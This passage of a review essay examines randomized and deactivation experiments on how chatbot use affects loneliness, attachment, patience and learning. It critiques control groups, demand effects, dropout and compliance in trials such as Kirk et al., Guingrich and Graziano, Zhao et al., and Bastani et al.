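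Attachment, by contrast, increased. Every week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. The relationship-seeking versions raised this rating by 6 points on average. The rating also rose over the month in all groups, slightly faster with warmer chatbots. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid task. Losing the paid task may explain part of the rise but not the difference between the groups, since the pay was the same for everyone. Both appeal and attachment were highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1.

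Kirk and colleagues describe this as "liking" and "wanting" diverging, as they do in addiction. They also looked for the pattern in individuals, and found that 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time while growing sadder about parting from it. There was about one more such case for every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The researchers call this pattern a dependency profile, which is a strong term for what they measured. Their main classification used only the direction of each person's two trends, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone who has come to find the chatbot tedious and can't give it up.

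The warm versions did not noticeably improve or harm people's emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health, a score based on depression, anxiety and well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, based on loneliness and social ties, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small effects of warmth over a month. This comparison can't be used to tell whether talking to a chatbot at all was good or bad for people, because both groups talked to one.

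The researchers also had 1,506 other people talk to the chatbot once and answer the health questions again about a month later. These people came from the same pool as the participants in the month-long study, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so comparisons between them are not experimental. In the month-long study, people who talked about personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about policy (−0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.11 to −0.01). The researchers suggest that the personal conversations failed to bring a benefit but did no direct harm, because only the policy group did better than the people who had a single session. They report the policy group's advantage as 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. One of these figures is probably a misprint, since the estimate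 should be in the middle of the interval.

Comparisons within each of the two studies are experimental, but even these are hard to compare across studies. After a month of use, people with relationship-seeking chatbots were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people with relationship-avoiding ones. A month after a single conversation, the difference was 1.3 points and not significant. Repetition may not explain the larger effect, because the people who used a chatbot for a month answered straight after their last conversation, while those who had a single conversation had not talked to the chatbot for weeks. The effect of a single conversation could have faded in that time, and the effect of twenty might also fade.

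### Word games, ordinary life and no task at all

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing the *New York Times* word games. They wanted a control activity as similar as possible to chatting, apart from the companion. Both activities involve typing words alone in an app that gives small rewards and advertises a subscription. Both also gave participants a new daily routine, so if a new routine improves people's mood, it should do so in both groups.

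Without such a group, a change over time is hard to attribute to the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano note that in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across all the versions. They add that this may only reflect a trend in the population.

Among the 155 people who finished the word-game trial, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale that covers friendships, family and community), or in how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the puzzle group after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not after three. Either Replika increased this wish or the puzzles reduced it.

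The trial was too small for its null results to be good evidence that Replika had no effect. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is about 0.45 or more. If Replika had changed social health by a *d* of 0.20, the trial would have had about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers asked participants about their social health again. Their answers could have shown whether any change outlasted the chatbot use, but the paper reports only how many people had continued their assigned activity: 22% of the Replika users who answered and 62% of the players.

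A third kind of control group carries on as usual. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks. They asked 89 of them to talk to one of four commercial chatbots about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, and the other 60 to use AI as they normally would. The daily talkers' attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points. But they rated their attachment to the chatbot they had been using, while the control group rated their attachment to AI in general. People may feel attached to a specific product more easily than to AI in general, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the questions they were asked.

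Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 participants to an agreeable chatbot, a challenging chatbot or one of two control groups for three weeks. One control group used a neutral chatbot, and the other only completed surveys at the start and end. Each chatbot user had twelve conversations about questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose so that easy agreement might do some harm. Users of the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one (*d* = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (*d* = −0.03).

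The 0.20-point difference in satisfaction compares the agreeable chatbot with the neutral one, not with no chatbot, so it doesn't by itself show that the agreeable chatbot did harm. The neutral chatbot sets out several sides of a quarrel, which may help people get on with their friends. If it raised satisfaction by 0.19 points, the agreeable one had almost no effect. The no-AI group took only the first and last surveys, so its responses can't show how satisfaction changed in between.

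| Comparison | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Another chatbot | Does this way of building a chatbot change people more than that way? | Whether either is better than none |
| Another activity | Does chatting change people in a way that a similar pastime does not? | Whether the pastime changed them too |
| Ordinary life or no task | What happens when people add a daily chatbot to their lives? | Whether the chatbot did it, or the routine, the pay and the researchers' attention |

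The best control depends on the disposition being studied. Word games suit a study of loneliness but not one of persistence, because three weeks of crosswords might make people more persistent, and a chatbot that had no effect would then look harmful. For patience, researchers could compare a chatbot that answers at once with an otherwise identical one that takes twenty seconds, which would test whether speed itself makes people less willing to wait. They would still need a group without a chatbot to find out whether the slower version also changes people's patience.

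### Participants who guess the purpose

People in these trials know they are in a study, and many can guess what the researchers hope or fear to find. If they adjust their answers to fit, psychologists call the result a demand effect. For example, if researchers ask a man to talk to Replika for three weeks and then rate how it has affected his family relationships, he may feel that he should have noticed an effect.

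Guingrich and Graziano asked such a question, and people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52). But seeing Replika as humanlike was not significantly related to people's scores on the social health scale. The scale may have missed real changes, or people who credit a chatbot with a mind may also describe its effects on them more dramatically. The researchers conclude that chatbots affect social life through people's perception of them as humanlike. Random assignment does not support that conclusion, because people were not assigned to see Replika as humanlike. The same is true of Ibrahim and colleagues' suggestion that satisfaction fell because the chatbot came close to friends and family in making people feel understood.

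Comparing one chatbot with another is the best protection against demand effects. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't tell participants which version they had, and each person used only one, so few would have guessed that the trial was about flattery. Users of the neutral version probably made the same guesses about the study's purpose as the other participants. A trial that compares using a chatbot with not using one lacks this protection, because everyone knows which group they are in.

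Researchers can also observe what people do. At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could either leave at once or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot. Their pay was fixed, so those who stayed gave up time for no extra money. The 44% who stayed had reported much more sadness about parting than those who left (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100), so the sadness ratings were consistent with behavior. But people may also say goodbye out of politeness. Many said goodbye even to the coldest version, and on average participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the relationship-avoiding ones.

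The null results in these trials are some evidence that participants did not mostly report what they thought the researchers expected. If they had, they should have reported changes in loneliness and well-being too, and they hardly did. But this does not rule out the problem. Newspapers have described chatbots both as a cure for loneliness and as a cause of it, so participants may hold opposite expectations that cancel out in the average.

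A more direct check for demand effects is to tell a random half of the participants that the researchers expect chatbots to make people more patient, tell the other half that they expect the reverse, and explain the deception afterwards. If the two halves differ by 0.2 standard deviations in how patient they say they are, an effect of 0.1 in the main comparison isn't credible. If they give the same answers, demand effects are probably small.

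### Whether people do as they are asked

Guingrich and Graziano had participants take a time-stamped screenshot at the start and end of each session, and a researcher checked each one within 12 hours of receiving it. People who managed fewer than four days in a week risked losing their place, and a full week earned a $10 bonus. On average, participants completed 6.6 days out of seven. Kirk and colleagues were more lenient, allowing one missed session each week, and 79% of participants still completed everything. A screenshot shows only that an app was open, though. Ibrahim and colleagues required at least seven exchanges in each conversation, which is harder to do without paying attention.

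Compliance is a bigger problem in the control group. "No AI" in these trials means no assigned AI, and people in that group can still ask their own chatbot about a quarrel with their mother. If *p*₁ is the share of the chatbot group who use a chatbot as the trial intends, and *p*₀ is the share of the control group who do so anyway, then

$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}} \times (p_1 - p_0)$$

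provided that the effect is about the same for everyone. With 90% in the first group and 30% in the second, a true *d* of 0.30 shrinks to 0.18. Researchers can divide by the difference to undo the shrinkage, as in the calculation for the Italian ban on ChatGPT, but only if they know how much both groups used chatbots. *Tailored to you* asked participants about their other AI use and found that taking it into account did not change the results. As more people use chatbots every day, *p*₀ will rise, and "no AI" will become harder to find.

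Dropout can make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable, especially in trials of patience, because impatient people are the most likely to quit a tedious study. Suppose 100 people with an average patience of 3.5 start a month of daily chats, and the 20 least patient, who average 2.9, drop out. The remaining 80 average 3.65. If nobody drops out of the control group, the chatbot will seem to have increased patience by 0.15 points, or a *d* of 0.25 if the standard deviation is 0.6.

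The usual safeguard is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stopped chatting. This works well if researchers can still question the people who stopped, but otherwise they have to estimate the missing answers. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated them with a method that assumes the collected data can account for who went missing. Guingrich and Graziano analysed only the people who finished, as they had said in advance they would, and so did *Tailored to you*.

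Dropout was fairly even in most of these trials. In the word-game trial, about 13% of the Replika group and 17% of the players dropped out. Ibrahim and colleagues report dropout of 15.7% in the chatbot groups and 10% in the no-AI group, with no significant difference between conditions. But their test statistic (χ² = 2.05, *p* = 0.36) fits a comparison of three groups, presumably the three chatbots. Dropout is therefore less likely to have biased their comparisons between chatbots than their comparisons with no AI, where one group had to complete twelve conversations and the other only had to fill in two surveys.

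### Assigned and chosen conversations

A common objection to all these trials is that participants are paid to talk to a chatbot on a schedule, such as ten minutes a day. Real users start a conversation when something matters to them, perhaps after an argument, and stop when they have had enough. *Tailored to you* acknowledges this limitation in its own design, in which participants discussed a set topic each day and the chatbot kept them to it. Chandra and colleagues repeatedly reminded their daily users that the researchers could read every conversation, which probably made them less frank.

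Researchers can reduce this artificiality while still assigning people at random. Guingrich and Graziano gave participants no prompts, and waited until the trial was over to ask permission to read their chats, so that participants would not hold back for fear of being read. Kirk and colleagues let participants choose from 25 topics, and a third of their participants had already used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year.

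The harder part of the objection is that a trial estimates the average effect on everyone it recruits, including people who would never have chosen a companion chatbot. Most of the Replika group seem to have been such people, given how few continued using it. People who would have chosen one might be affected more, because they take the conversations more seriously, or less, because they have already changed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the main effects did not depend significantly on people's earlier trust in AI advice, their agreeableness or the strength of their social networks. That is mildly reassuring, though a trial needs far more people to detect a difference between two effects than a single effect.

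One remedy is to ask people which chatbot they would prefer and then assign them one at random, whatever they answer. Ibrahim and colleagues measured preferences in a separate experiment, in which 500 people tried all three of their chatbots and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. If a trial recorded preferences before assignment, researchers could estimate the effect of an agreeable chatbot separately for people who want one. Another option is to give a random half of the participants a free subscription and let them use it however they like. Their conversations would be natural, but many people would hardly use the subscription, and when the two groups differ little in use, researchers need a very large sample to detect an effect.

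One advantage of artificial conditions is that researchers can keep the chatbot the same throughout the study. Kirk et al. and Ibrahim et al. each built their chatbots on one fixed version of a language model. A commercial product may change mid-study, and a change in participants' answers could then come from the update.

### What the trials measured

Most outcomes in these trials are either participants' feelings and circumstances at the time or their opinions about AI. Loneliness and recent low mood last longer than a state in the strict sense, but they can also pass without any change in disposition, so they belong in the first column below.

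| Trial | States and recent circumstances | Attitudes to AI | General dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Loneliness, time with others | Emotional dependence, problematic use | None |
| Kirk and colleagues | Mood, emotional and social health | Liking, attachment, wish for AI companionship, beliefs about AI consciousness | None |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Loneliness, social health, wish for company | Seeing the chatbot as humanlike | Social competence and sociability, with no result reported |
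| Ibrahim and colleagues | Mood, social satisfaction, time with others | Feeling understood by AI, preferring its advice | Intellectual humility, self-enhancement |
| *Tailored to you* | Depth of the day's conversation | Closeness, usefulness, norms about chatbots | Self-efficacy |
| Chandra and colleagues | None of note | Attachment, dependence, perceived empathy | Liking for other people |

Most of the clear effects are in the middle column. For example, Kirk and colleagues found that people who used relationship-seeking chatbots saw the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points out of 100, and believed somewhat more strongly that AI systems in general are conscious. Changes in beliefs about AI can matter a great deal, but they can happen without changing dispositions such as a person's patience with their children.

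For a few outcomes, it is hard to tell whether a disposition changed. In *Tailored to you*, people whose chatbot had no profile of them felt less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice after five days than they had at the start. This could be a change in how they deal with others, but it is another before-and-after comparison. The experimental comparison found that people whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile ended up more comfortable asking experts than the non-personalised group (*d* = 0.29). Five days of talking to an AI about relationships may have made its advice come to mind more easily, and a month later people might be as willing to call a friend as before.

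The same study included a small test of how carefully people checked an AI's suggestions. Participants collected unusual uses for a household object, believing that their bonus depended partly on the ideas being workable, and an AI suggested some impossible ones. People with personalised chatbots accepted about as many impossible ideas as the others (*d* of 0.05 and 0.07). All the groups had spent five days with a chatbot, so the test can't show whether chatbots make people less careful, but a trial with a no-AI group could use the same test.

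In the last column, every result that compares assigned groups is close to zero. Compared with the control group, self-efficacy (people's general confidence that they can cope) differed by *d* = −0.09 with the chatbot that had a memory and *d* = 0.00 with the one that had a profile. Self-enhancement, the tendency to rate oneself above the average person, was not significantly higher with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one (*d* = 0.06). Chandra and colleagues measured how much people like spending time with others. According to Guingrich and Graziano, this rose over the five weeks among people who talked to the chatbot daily.

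Intellectual humility is the only outcome that measures patience, empathy or careful reasoning in the way a trial would need to. Ibrahim and colleagues made it a primary outcome, measured it before and after, and found a difference of *d* = 0.01 between people who used the agreeable chatbot and those who used the neutral one. If their four groups were about the same size, the 95% interval extends roughly 0.15 in either direction, or a little less after adjusting for people's first scores. A large effect over three weeks is therefore very unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Two opposite effects could also have cancelled out, if flattery lowered people's scores while growing deference to the chatbot raised them.

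Several of the teams gave a relevant questionnaire only once. Chandra and colleagues measured impulsivity, the closest trait to impatience measured in any of these trials, when selecting participants. Guingrich and Graziano gave a short personality test only on the first day. *Tailored to you* asked about Need for Cognition to give the chatbot information about its user.

Repeating such a questionnaire would take a few minutes per person. To detect an effect on patience of 0.10 standard deviations, researchers would need about 800 people in each of two groups, assuming that scores at the start and end of the trial correlate at 0.70. Kirk and colleagues had almost exactly that many on each side of their main comparison. Researchers should also give the questionnaire again some weeks after the last conversation and ask a friend or partner of each participant to fill one in.

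## Experiments that take AI away

As people who don't use AI become harder to find, researchers can take AI away from users instead of giving it to non-users. In a deactivation experiment, they recruit existing users and randomly assign some of them to stop for a time, as earlier studies have done with social media. This design also lets researchers study the effects of long exposure. They couldn't assign people to use ChatGPT for three years, but many people have already used it that long, and some will stop for two weeks if paid.

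### Stopping is not the reverse of starting

Suppose a woman would score 3.6 for patience if she had never used a chatbot. The table shows three possible outcomes for her after two years of daily use, and what a deactivation experiment would find in each case.

| What happened | Never used | Still using | Two weeks after stopping | Apparent effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use made her less patient, but she recovers quickly | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.6 | A gain of 0.2 |
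| Use made her less patient for good | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | None |
| Use did nothing, but losing the chatbot irritates her | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 | A loss of 0.2 |

With *Y* for her patience, the effect of her two years of use has two parts:

$$Y_{\text{using}} - Y_{\text{never}} = (Y_{\text{using}} - Y_{\text{stopped}}) + (Y_{\text{stopped}} - Y_{\text{never}})$$

A deactivation experiment estimates only the part of AI's effect that disappears when people stop using it, so it would miss a lasting change of disposition. If stopping has no effect on patience, chatbots may never have affected it or may have changed it permanently. Researchers could learn something about lasting changes by following people for months after they stop. If their patience kept rising long after the irritation of stopping had worn off, and the patience of people who kept using AI did not, chatbots had probably made them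 less patient.

The irritation in the last row of the table is realistic. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to do without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Participants put tasks off until the study was over, settled for rougher English in their emails, and found it tiresome to think up search terms. One gave up looking for information about some equipment because it took too long. A persistence test that week might have made them look quick to give up, but Oh and colleagues attribute the difficulties to working routines built around instant help rather than to a loss of skill. All the participants, however, said AI had hindered their skills, and one described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". With no comparison group and only four days, the study can't show which view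 is right.

*Beyond Code* (2025) uses a country's temporary ban on ChatGPT to estimate how losing access affects software developers' productivity. Novices' productivity fell by 15.2%, while that of more experienced developers did not change significantly. The drop doesn't show that ChatGPT had weakened the novices' skills, because losing any useful tool slows people down. The study describes the novices' recovery as incomplete four weeks after the ban ended. But it reports that no group's productivity at that point differed significantly from its level before the ban, so the remaining shortfall may be due to chance.

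### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. They had both groups abstain in the hope that dropout would be more even and participants would be less inclined to give the expected answers.

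A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. It also detected ChatGPT messages sent from a phone by checking the list of recent conversations in each participant's account. For other companies' phone apps, the researchers had to rely on what participants told them. Participants who complied received $80 for the two weeks or $5.71 for the single day, plus up to $22.25 for answering surveys. The study included five surveys over three weeks, eleven short daily questionnaires, and a follow-up survey two weeks after the end.

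The table compares how much the two groups changed from before the experiment, in standard deviations. A positive number means a larger increase in the two-week group.

| Outcome | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 | 0.053 |
| Social interactions per day | 0.15 | 0.007 |
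| Time spent socialising per day | 0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | 0.576 |

Mood and general psychological well-being did not change significantly. The effect on loneliness was small, and its *p*-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. Zhao and colleagues had preregistered loneliness as a primary outcome, along with the direction they expected. They used a different statistical model from the one they had registered, but report that an analysis closer to the original plan gave similar estimates.

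The differences in daily interactions and socialising time grew over the two weeks, which suggests that people took a while to rearrange their days. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement and 42.3% described little or no change. In 7.7%, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. For example, some had asked relatives for recipes or come up with ideas with colleagues.

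This fits a simple account in which people ask AI the questions they used to ask each other, and lose the small talk that came with them. It also fits an observation by Oh and colleagues, whose participants were reluctant to bother other people with questions, though two who did so found people more helpful than AI.

Zhao and colleagues tested the account by checking whether social contact after one week explained loneliness at the end of the experiment. In separate analyses, time spent socialising accounted for a fall in loneliness of 0.025 standard deviations, and satisfaction with social contact accounted for a fall of 0.054. But the researchers did not randomly assign socialising, and people who already feel less lonely after a week may go out more.

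Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts when they stopped using AI (*p* = 0.021). Assuming the researchers standardised account age like their other measures, the effect was about −0.21 for people with accounts one standard deviation older than average and close to zero for those with accounts one standard deviation newer. Perhaps AI gradually replaces more of a person's interactions with others, but early adopters may also differ from later ones in age, work or temperament. Daily minutes of AI use made no detectable difference to the effect (*p* = 0.965), which weakens an explanation based on accumulated exposure, although people report their minutes inaccurately.

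None of these outcomes is a disposition. A man who asks his sister for a recipe because ChatGPT is blocked may just have more occasions to ask, without being any more sociable than before. Knowing that he asks her more often is still useful to someone worried about loneliness.

### Who agrees to stop, and who stays in the study

To join the experiment, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone whose job depends on AI would probably refuse, as might someone deeply attached to a companion chatbot. One participant in Oh and colleagues' study said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among those who agree, but the result may not apply to those who refuse. In the larger experiment, 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up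 only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who use chatbots for company.

Blinding is impossible because participants know whether they have a chatbot, and daily questions about how many people they have met make it easy to guess what the researchers are studying. The lack of any clear change in mood or well-being suggests that participants did not simply report that life was better without AI. But many may believe that AI replaces human company, and that belief would produce the pattern the researchers found. Phone call records would provide a check that doesn't rely on self-reports.

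Dropout was uneven despite the one-day control group. After two weeks, 85.9% of the two-week group answered the survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group, perhaps because the control group had much less money at stake. This could create a false effect if the extra 11.7% who left the control group were people whose loneliness was falling. If dropout was otherwise alike in the two groups, a false effect of 0.10 standard deviations would require their loneliness to have fallen about 0.85 standard deviations (0.10/0.117) more than that of the people who stayed. A gap that large is unlikely, but a gap of only 0.1 standard deviations would be enough to extend the confidence interval to zero. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the data for dropout, though reweighting can correct only for differences they had measured.

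Cheating probably matters less. Of the people in the two-week group who answered the final survey, 81% had fully complied. If the experiment had no effect on the rest, the effect on those who complied would be −0.10/0.81, or about −0.12. But a single detected message counted as a violation, so many of the others probably abstained on most days. In that case, the effect on those who complied would be closer to −0.10.

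### Why the difference outlasted the abstinence

Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone was free to use AI again, people in the two-week group were still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations (interval about 0.03 to 0.30). This does not show that the effect grew after the experiment ended, because the two estimates are well within each other's margin of error and fewer people answered the second time (76% of the two-week group and 66% of the control group).

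The difference may have lasted because people did not fully go back to AI. The two-week group reported spending less time on it than the control group, by 0.43 standard deviations. If those reports are accurate, the follow-up measured the effect of continued lower use rather than what remains once people return to their old habits. But the reports could overstate the reduction if people who have just given up AI for two weeks like to think that they have cut down. The ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in use, but the estimate for time spent (−0.11, with an interval of roughly −1.0 to 0.8) is compatible with both no reduction and a large one.

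Another possibility is that the fortnight started a change that continued by itself. For example, a woman who rang an old friend for advice while ChatGPT was blocked may now get a call from that friend every Sunday. That would be a lasting change in her life, but not necessarily in her character.

At the follow-up, the two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Neither difference had been significant at the end of the two weeks. People who find they can manage without AI might well think better of their own abilities, and a lasting rise in confidence would be closer to a change of disposition than anything else in the experiment. But the experiment measured several outcomes, and these effects appeared only at the second of two measurements, so another trial is needed to confirm them.

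### Losing the assistant in the middle of a task

Liu and colleagues removed AI after minutes of use rather than years. They recruited 1,222 people for three experiments and randomly gave about half of them a sidebar assistant based on the language model GPT-5. The assistant had been given each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 5 to 12 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems without AI.

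| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, AI group and control | Skipped, AI group and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% (*d* = −0.45) | 20% and 11% (*d* = 0.27) |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% and 77% (*d* = −0.20) | 10% and 7% (*d* = 0.10) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% (*d* = −0.42) | 8% and 1% (*d* = 0.42) |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment. That experiment was the largest and corrected the flawed exclusions of the first. In the third, participants read two short texts that disagreed about something, such as whether competitive video gaming is a sport, and chose how one author would reply to the other. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. Even so, skips were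 rare. The percentages correspond to about 20 of the AI group's 255 final problems and two or three of the control group's 249, so a few uninterested participants could have produced much of the difference.

The solving scores reflect both ability and willingness to try, because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. In the second experiment, the AI group skipped 10% of the problems and solved 71%, so they solved about 79% of those they attempted. The control group solved about 83% of those they attempted. Skipping therefore accounts for roughly half of the six-percentage-point gap between the groups' scores, and wrong answers account for the rest.

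The AI group may have got more answers wrong because the control group had improved more, rather than because the AI group had lost a skill. While the AI group was getting answers from the assistant, the control group was practising on similar fractions and seeing the correct solution after each mistake. The AI group is also unlikely to have forgotten how to multiply fractions in a quarter of an hour.

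The extra skipping was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers. They made up 61% of the AI group in the second experiment and skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% for people who had asked for hints or clarification and 7% for the control group. All these groups had skipped about equally often in the test beforehand, but they may not have been equally persistent to begin with. That test consisted of three easy problems, which hardly anybody skipped (about 2% even among the answer-seekers), so it could not have revealed who gives up when problems get hard. Such people may also be the most likely to ask for answers.

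A changed expectation of help explains the results at least as well as a loss of persistence does. Participants had just lost an assistant that solved hard problems in seconds. In the second and third experiments, the control group also lost a sidebar, but it contained only worked examples or reading tips, which they would probably not miss much. If the researchers had tested people again the next day, when no one expected an assistant, the difference between the groups might have disappeared. Paying for correct answers, which Liu and colleagues did not do, would also help distinguish these explanations. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which all participants finished a task, then answered questions without AI and were paid for correct answers.

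### Learning with AI and being tested without it

Schools provide stronger incentives than most online experiments. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints but withheld answers, or only textbooks and notes.

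Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower (about 0.2 standard deviations) in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored almost the same in the exam as the textbook group. The ordinary chatbot gave correct answers only about half the time, but its mistakes don't seem to explain the poor exam results, because pupils did not do significantly worse on the kinds of problem where it most often reasoned wrongly. Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used it as a crutch and missed the practice. The exam counted towards pupils' grades, so they had a reason to try, which makes lost willingness a less likely explanation than in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Most likely, pupils failed to gain a skill. The exam came at the end of the same session, so it doesn't show how long the disadvantage lasted.

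Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 Brazilian business students to prepare a ten-minute presentation about artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT or without AI. About 45 days later, he gave a surprise test to the 85 students who came back. The ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, and the other group answered 68.5% correctly (*d* = 0.68, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.12).

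Barcaui concludes that people forget material faster when they learn it with AI, but he did not test anyone when they finished studying. The ChatGPT group may have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate. They also studied for less time, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Adjusting for study time shrinks the gap in test scores from 1.1 to 0.65 points out of 10, but students chose how long to study, so the adjusted comparison is not purely experimental. Each student also seems to have prepared only one topic, while the test covered all of them. Nobody checked whether the other group avoided AI, and any AI use there could have made the measured difference too small.

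Study time may explain why Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed AI spent as long on the task as the others, but they spent more of that time reading and searching and less of it writing. They scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead (*p* = 0.068), and graders rated the essays they then wrote without AI 0.24 higher.

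Some of the immediate advantage may come from cheating, since more students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test. Excluding those who admitted it reduced the gain from 0.28 to 0.15. The second test, a week later, is better evidence because proctors saw no violations and no student reported any. How students used AI seems to matter here too, since those who had it write their essay showed no advantage in their own essays a week later. However, they were only 9% of the AI users and had chosen to work that way.

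Across 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes compiled, AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Many of those studies tested specially designed tutors, so the average does not show how ordinary chatbots affect learning. Results also vary for adults at work. In one experiment they cite, an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work but not their junior colleagues'. In another, by Shen and Tamkin, developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a test without AI.

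### Months and years of use

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school pupils for up to 30 months. They asked each pupil when they had started using AI, and compared the change in each starter's marks with the change among pupils who never started. After six months of AI use, homework scores were up by 18% and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores in monthly closed-book exams were down by 20%. The losses in entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size, which was 24% for high school and 18% for university.

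If these estimates are right, experiments lasting an hour or a week miss most of the harm. But pupils chose when to start using a chatbot, and some may have started because they were losing interest in school. The fall in monthly scores is also very large, at 1.4 standard deviations. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across subjects makes the standard deviation unusually small, and that the effect would be about half as large by the more common measure. Even the halved effect is several times the one Bastani and colleagues found.

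About four in five AI users finished their homework faster than the quickest pupils without AI, and the losses were concentrated among these faster users. AI users who spent a normal amount of time on homework did about as well in exams as non-users. The pupils who rushed had probably missed practice, and gaps in one month's material would make the next month's harder to follow. They may also have become less willing to work hard at anything difficult, but exam marks can't distinguish this from missed practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers a similarly long period, eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, but also relies on differences in AI use that were not randomly assigned.

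Strömberg and colleagues connect their results to *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a well-known essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues. People who wrote with ChatGPT were worse at recalling their own arguments, and recordings showed weaker brain connectivity as they wrote. Failing to remember sentences that a machine composed is not the loss of a skill, and less brain activity during assisted writing is a change of state. In a final session, ChatGPT users wrote unaided and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT, but only 18 of the 54 participants returned for it, too few to establish whether either effect carries over to writing without AI.

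Clearer evidence of lost skill would have to come from people who were competent before they had AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an observational study of colonoscopies at several centres. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors detected adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4%, about a fifth lower. These doctors had already learned the skill, but they may have lost some of it, or they may have got used to a system that points things out and begun to look less carefully. Patients or workloads may also have changed between the two periods. The AI analyses images and does not converse, so the result applies to chatbots only by analogy.

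### Separating lost skill from changed expectations

A two-week deactivation experiment could help distinguish these explanations if, on the last day, both groups attempted the same hard problems without AI. The control group, having used AI until that morning, would lose it suddenly, as Liu and colleagues' participants did. The deactivation group would have had two weeks to get used to working without it. If people give up because they expect help, the control group should skip more problems. If years of AI use have made people less persistent in a way that two weeks can't undo, both groups should skip about equally often, and more often than similar people who have never used AI.

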